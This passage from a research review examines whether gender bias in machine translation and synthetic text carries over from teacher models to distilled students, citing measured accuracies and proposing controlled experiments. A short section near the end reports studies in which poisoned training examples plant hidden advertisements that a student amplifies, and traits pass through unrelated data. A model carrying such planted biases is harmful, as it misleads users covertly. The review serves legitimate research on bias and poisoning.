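| Separate models, all data | 79.8% | 95.1% | 79.3% | 93.8% |

Accuracy for women more than doubled, and the separate models' BLEU stayed the same. Fine-tuning could therefore change the inherited default, and the student had enough capacity to produce feminine forms. The separate models are weak evidence that it could also choose between masculine and feminine forms, because each was fine-tuned on only one gender. The single model had to choose between them, and it became less accurate for men.

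The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of balanced data. Both single models learned from balanced batches, because even in the version with all the data, the researchers repeated women's talks so that each batch had equal numbers from women and men. Both models also received the speaker's gender as a label. A fair test would be to fine-tune the same student without labels, once on balanced talks and once on the original mix.

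Bansal and colleagues rewrote the machine translations to match the speaker's gender, and their experiment is still the best evidence that a student's errors come from its training text.

### The experiment still missing

No published study appears to have varied the teacher's decoding, the student's size and the teacher's quality separately in a language that marks gender. English to German would be a good choice, because most German occupation nouns have distinct masculine and feminine forms and the annotators in Vamvas and Sennrich's validation agreed closely about them. The experiment would need four ingredients:

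- **Decoding:** each teacher translates the same English sentences twice, once with beam search and once by plain sampling, with one translation per sentence in both cases. The teachers should train without label smoothing so that their samples are usable.
- **Size:** students have 270, 51 and 18 million parameters.
- **Teacher quality:** two teachers have the same size and similar BLEU but differ in female accuracy. Fine-tuning one teacher on a small balanced set could produce the other.
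- **Baselines:** at each size, a model trains on the human translations of the same sentences.

This gives twelve kinds of student and three kinds of baseline, and the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The teacher's search | Students of sampled text are more accurate for women than students of beam search text, even at 270 million parameters |
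| The student's size | Students fall further behind the same-size baselines as they get smaller |
| The teacher's errors | Students of the more accurate teacher do better for women, and students tend to fail on the same sentences as their teachers |

The causes could also combine. For example, if sampling helped only the small students, that would suggest the search does harm mainly when a student can't learn to use the gender cue. Training on sampled text usually lowers a student's overall quality, so the researchers would have to report BLEU and male accuracy alongside female accuracy.

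Three runs of each kind would be too few. In Vamvas and Sennrich's experiment, three German student models that differed only in their teacher's random starting point scored 26.4%, 26.8% and 11.4% for women, a standard deviation of about 9 points. With five runs, the comparison of decoding methods would have 30 students on each side. If all of them varied as much as those three, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points, small enough to detect an effect of 5 points. This would require training 75 models plus the teachers. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues trained 482, though on smaller corpora.

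The test should score the students' own translations, because Vamvas and Sennrich found that distilled models' rankings of ready-made sentences can be a poor guide to their output. The evaluator should differ from the teachers in both model family and training data. German speakers should also check a sample from each kind of student without knowing which model produced it, because even such an evaluator may have the same masculine default as the teachers.

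## Language models trained on other models' text

In most of the translation experiments so far, the teacher was a dedicated translation model that used beam search, and the student started with random parameters. Developers now often generate training text with a large language model, often by sampling instead of using beam search. The student is usually a language model already pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, and its new training data may mix synthetic text with human text.

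Any of these changes could make the student less biased. Sampling can keep feminine forms that beam search would discard. A pretrained student may already be able to connect "her" with "doctor", and human translations may contain feminine forms that the teacher wouldn't write. But how much each change helps depends on the details of the training.

### A translator trained on Gemini's output

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. The teacher was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's commercial language models. The students were three versions of Gemma 3, an open language model, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The training had five steps:

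1. Google collected a million pieces of text for each language pair.
2. Gemini translated each piece twice, once with greedy decoding and once by sampling. An automatic quality metric called MetricX scored both translations, and Google kept the pieces for which sampling improved the score most.
3. Gemini sampled 128 translations of each remaining piece, and Google used MetricX to select the best. This produced up to 10,000 examples per language pair.
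4. Google fine-tuned Gemma 3 on these examples, on human translations for additional languages with little data, and on general instructions and answers, which made up 30% of the mix.
5. Google then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, with several quality measures as the reward.

The human translations were for lower-resource languages, so the German translation examples appear to have come only from Gemini. If so, mixing in human text would do little to restore missing German feminine forms.

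Step 3 uses sampling, but the metric determines which sample the student is trained on. If a teacher gives "Ärztin" a probability of 30% in a sentence with no gender cue, about 38 of the 128 samples will be feminine. Even at a probability of 2%, about 92% of such sets (1 − 0.98¹²⁸) would contain at least one feminine sample. If the metric's scores don't depend on gender, about 30% of the selected translations will be feminine, as with plain sampling. If it scores "Arzt" slightly higher every time, the feminine share could fall towards zero, as it does with beam search. The outcome may depend on the metric, as it did in *Watching the Watchers*.

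Reinforcement learning may also pass on the teacher's choices. One of the rewards was ChrF, which compares the student's translation with a reference, in this case Gemini's translation. If Gemini wrote "der Arzt", the student gets a slightly higher reward for writing "der Arzt" too.

The 12-billion-parameter student had a better average MetricX score than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Professional translators preferred the largest student to the original Gemma 3 of the same size for most of the ten language pairs they judged, though not for English to German. Both evaluations measured overall translation quality, not gender accuracy.

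### Gender errors in possible teachers

Language models still make gender errors that a student model could copy. Manna and colleagues found that when the English gave no gender cue, Llama 2 used a masculine Italian noun about 85% of the time. The rate was about the same for TowerBase, which is Llama 2 trained further on multilingual and translated text, and 75% for TowerInstruct, which is TowerBase fine-tuned on translation instructions.

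TowerInstruct was also more accurate than Llama 2 when the sentence contained "she". Its female accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 23.3%, but its male accuracy was lower (72.9% compared with 80.8%). Two older translation models, mBART and NLLB-200, had female accuracies of 46.5% and 41.8%. Llama 2 therefore had much lower female accuracy than the dedicated translation models until it was trained for translation.

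Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, extended the tests to four languages and to two newer translators, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, whose developers started from Google's Gemma 2. The table gives minimal-pair accuracy and the share of masculine nouns when there is no cue:

| Model | Italian, pairs right | Italian, masculine without a cue | German, pairs right | German, masculine without a cue |
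|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9% | 85.8% | 20.4% | 87.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 76.3% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 10.2% | 85.7% | 23.9% | 86.1% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 78.1% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 89.1% | 79.9% | 89.4% |

TowerPlus followed the pronoun best and also had the strongest masculine default. The Spanish and French results show the same combination. Training for translation can therefore teach a model to use gender cues without weakening its masculine default. If TowerPlus generated a synthetic corpus, most of the nouns with a clear cue would probably have the right gender, and nearly all the others would be masculine. A weak student might then learn mainly that occupation nouns are masculine.

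#### The components behind feminine forms

The same study searched the translation models for the parts that respond to gender cues. TowerInstruct has 1,024 attention heads, small components that each draw information from earlier words. The researchers ranked these heads by how strongly they attended to the pronoun while the model was writing the occupation noun and its article. They then switched off up to 20 of the highest-ranked heads and measured the probability of masculine and feminine articles.

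Switching off these heads disrupted feminine forms but had little effect on masculine ones. Manna and colleagues interpret this as a correction mechanism, in which a model needs context to override its masculine default.

This gives some support to the capacity explanation. If feminine forms depend on a few specialised components, a student that doesn't develop those components would default to masculine forms. A pretrained student might already have useful components, since the same heads responded to the pronoun in the original language models, although less strongly. The researchers didn't distill any models, so they couldn't test whether a student keeps these components.

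#### Results on ordinary sentences

WinoMT sentences are artificial and often hard to interpret. Rescigno and colleagues found fewer outright errors on sentences from TED talks. When the English made clear that a person was a woman and the Italian translation showed a gender, TowerInstruct used the feminine 104 times and the masculine 8 times. The older mBART used the feminine 88 times and the masculine 25 times.

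Where the English did not specify gender, however, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, almost the same as mBART's 221 and 29. A teacher like TowerInstruct may therefore make few clear gender errors in ordinary text but still add many masculine forms to the synthetic corpus.

#### Newer models

The most informative test of newer models uses Basque, which has no grammatical gender and no separate words for "he" and "she". *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* had 15 systems translate 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish, and most of them also into French. The systems included GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The study compared the gender used for each occupation in the translations with employment statistics from the Basque Country. All the systems used masculine forms more often than would be expected from those statistics.

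Housekeepers were the most extreme case. Women make up 96.5% of them in the statistics, but the systems used the masculine in Spanish roughly 85% of the time, about 24 times men's actual share. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp were among the furthest from the statistics for this occupation, while GPT-5 was among the closest. Nurse was the only occupation that several models consistently translated mainly in the feminine.

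GPT-5's translations also matched the differences between occupations best. The correlation between its share of feminine forms and the share of women in each occupation was 0.49, compared with 0.19 for Claude 4 Sonnet. This correlation can be fairly high even if a model uses too many masculine forms for every occupation, so GPT-5 could still default strongly to the masculine.

None of these masculine forms contradicts the Basque source, so the test is weak evidence of whether the models would follow a clear cue. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek with its reasoning mode off, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. ChatGPT still translated a male housekeeper as "la governante" when Manna and colleagues tried it in July 2026, but a single sentence can't show how common such errors are.

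### English stories with more women

Outside translation, language models may favour women. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers published its training data and the versions from each training stage. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model for stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender in the prompts. A second model identified each character's gender from names, titles and pronouns.

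Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. If a model originally wrote about a woman half the time, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that to 76%.

In most occupations, the share of women was higher in the stories than in the US workforce, but the differences between occupations remained, and carpenters and mechanics were still mostly men. A student trained on such stories might therefore inherit both occupational stereotypes and a general preference for women, while a student trained on translations would be more likely to inherit a masculine default.

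The example answers used for fine-tuning don't explain the change. Female words such as "she" were only 7.7% more common in them than male words, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Counts of gendered nouns in the training text, like those by Vamvas and Sennrich, may therefore not reliably predict what a pretrained student will do.

### Training on biased biographies

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested directly whether synthetic text makes a pretrained model more biased. Their main model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote short biographies of architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers. The researchers mixed these with real biographies of equal numbers of men and women. Synthetic text made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the mixture.

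They used six kinds of prompt to introduce bias. In some, they asked for a biography of one person and gave either the person's gender, sometimes with an age and a culture, or only a name. In others, they described two people who worked in the same place, such as a man and a woman, and asked for a biography of the outstanding one. A seventh, neutral prompt gave only the profession.

After fine-tuning Llama on each mixture, the researchers gave it three tasks:

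- identify a person's profession from a real biography
- recommend a salary for the person in a biography
- choose whom to hire from eight names, one male and one female from each of four cultures.

#### Accuracy and salaries

Adding synthetic biographies made the model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. This happened with every kind of prompt and every share of synthetic text. Prompts that compared two people reduced accuracy for women more than prompts about one person did.

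The change lowered the model's accuracy for women but narrowed the gap between women and men, because the model was more accurate for women to begin with. Li and colleagues' charts show accuracies of about 80–82% for men and 84.5–87% for women, though they describe the change as a widening gap between a majority and a minority.

The salary results are clearer evidence of growing inequality. Recommended salaries were already higher for men. After the model trained on synthetic biographies, they rose for both genders, but more for men. This held for every biased prompt except the one that compared two people by name only.

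In the hiring task, the neutral prompt produced the largest disparities. A developer could therefore make a model more biased without asking for biased text. The neutral prompt also produced more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architect, so a shortage of women in the synthetic text can't explain why accuracy for women fell. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned more about men during pretraining, but they didn't test this.

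#### Other models and repeated training

In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased synthetic ones and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the mixture. The effect reversed, with recommended salaries falling for men and rising for women, and the model choosing men less often in the hiring task. The researchers think this may be because OpenAI had already trained the model to be fair and inclusive, and the synthetic text reinforced that tendency.

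Four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, behaved like Llama. The salary gap was generally wider in the larger models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 shifted towards women, as GPT-4o-mini had. Synthetic text changed all of these models, but the direction of the change depended on the model.

The researchers also repeated the training for five rounds, with half of each round's text coming from the neutral prompt. Over the rounds, salaries rose for men and fell for women, and accuracy eventually fell for both.

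#### Why this isn't a teacher–student test

The models in this study mainly trained on their own output, and Li and colleagues leave training on another model's text for future work. The experiment therefore can't show whether a student becomes more biased than its teacher, or whether a small student inherits more bias than a large one. In translation, the closest parallel to a model training on its own output is a student the same size as its teacher, but that student would still have started from random parameters.

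The study also lacks a control that separates the effect of biased text from the effect of machine-written text in general. The neutral prompt comes closest, but its biographies weren't balanced by gender. A fair control would use the same number of synthetic biographies, half about men and half about women, with similar descriptions of both. If training with them also reduced accuracy for women, the biased prompts wouldn't be the main cause.

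Li and colleagues tried three remedies: adding a warning that the text may contain bias, replacing gendered words, and adding a loss term that made the model's representations of synthetic and real text more similar. All three reduced the drop in accuracy at identifying women's professions, but none worked best on every task.

### Repeated generation

*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025) found that gender bias did not worsen in every round when a model repeatedly built on its own text. If each round did make it worse, even a small bias would eventually become large. The study gave 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse," to the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The model wrote five new instructions from each, then five from each of those, and the third generation contained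 6,250.

The experiments started from sets of instructions with low, medium and high bias and used two main measures of bias. The first compares each instruction's embedding with those of typical male and female instructions, and counts the instruction as biased if its embedding is much closer to one than to the other. The second is the share of stereotypical pairings, such as "she" with "nurse", among instructions with gendered words.

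| Starting bias | Embedding measure, start | Embedding measure, third generation | Word pairings, start | Word pairings, third generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.467 | 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 | 0.203 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

On the embedding measure, bias rose by 36% when it started low and fell by 26% when it started high. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model shifts the bias in the text towards the model's own level, which they put at 0.11–0.13.

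Steady amplification would look different. If b is the bias in one generation, amplification multiplies it by a number a greater than 1 each time:

next b = a × b

A high starting level would then rise even further. If the text instead moves towards the model's own level m, each generation closes part of the distance:

next b = b + r × (m − b)

where r is between 0 and 1. With m = 0.12 and r = 0.5, a start of 0.08 leads to 0.10, 0.11 and 0.115, while a start of 0.27 leads to 0.195, 0.158 and 0.139. The model adds bias to text that has less than its usual amount and removes it from text that has more.

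The data fit this idea only roughly. After three generations, the run that started high was still at 0.203, well above the supposed common level. The starting values also come from very few examples, since 0.080 of 50 instructions is four. The word pairings became much more stereotyped in the run that started low and barely changed in the one that started high, which might mean that the model's own level on that measure is around 0.55.

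More importantly, nobody retrained the model between generations, so its level of bias stayed the same. In distillation, each student is a new model that could be more biased than its teacher. Li and colleagues did retrain their model in every round, and the salary gap kept growing. The two studies measured different things and don't contradict each other.

Kattamuri and colleagues also tried adding a gender-swapped version of each prompt, such as "male nurse". On average, this lowered the bias of a simple classifier trained on the text's embeddings by 91%, although the embedding measure itself went up. Without the swaps, the classifier's bias was 0.424 for the least biased starting set and only 0.057 for the most biased one, so it is hard to know how this measure relates to gender bias.

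### Planted biases and hidden traits

Distillation can amplify a deliberately planted bias. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025), 25 manipulated training examples led a teacher to give biased answers, such as hidden advertisements, 69.4% of the time on the targeted task, and its student did so 76.9% of the time. Traits can also pass through apparently unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a student trained on number sequences from a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats sometimes showed the same obsession.

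### The link nobody has tested

Evidence is missing on whether a pretrained student translation model inherits or amplifies the gender errors of a language model that wrote its training translations. Manna and colleagues measured gender errors in translation models before and after translation training, but they didn't compare training text written by people with text written by models. Li and colleagues varied the share of synthetic text, but they worked in English and mostly used a model's own output.

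Researchers could begin with Gemma 3 and TranslateGemma, since both are openly available. Running WinoMT on both models at each size would show whether the student became better or worse at translating references to women after Google's training. Testing Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same sentences would show whether the student's errors resemble the teacher's. But a change in the student could come from Gemini's translations, the use of MetricX to select samples, or reinforcement learning.

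To isolate the effect of the synthetic text, researchers would need to fine-tune two copies of the same version of Gemma 3 on the same English sentences, one with human German translations and the other with Gemini's. A third copy trained on randomly chosen Gemini samples would show whether selecting translations by a quality metric removes feminine forms.
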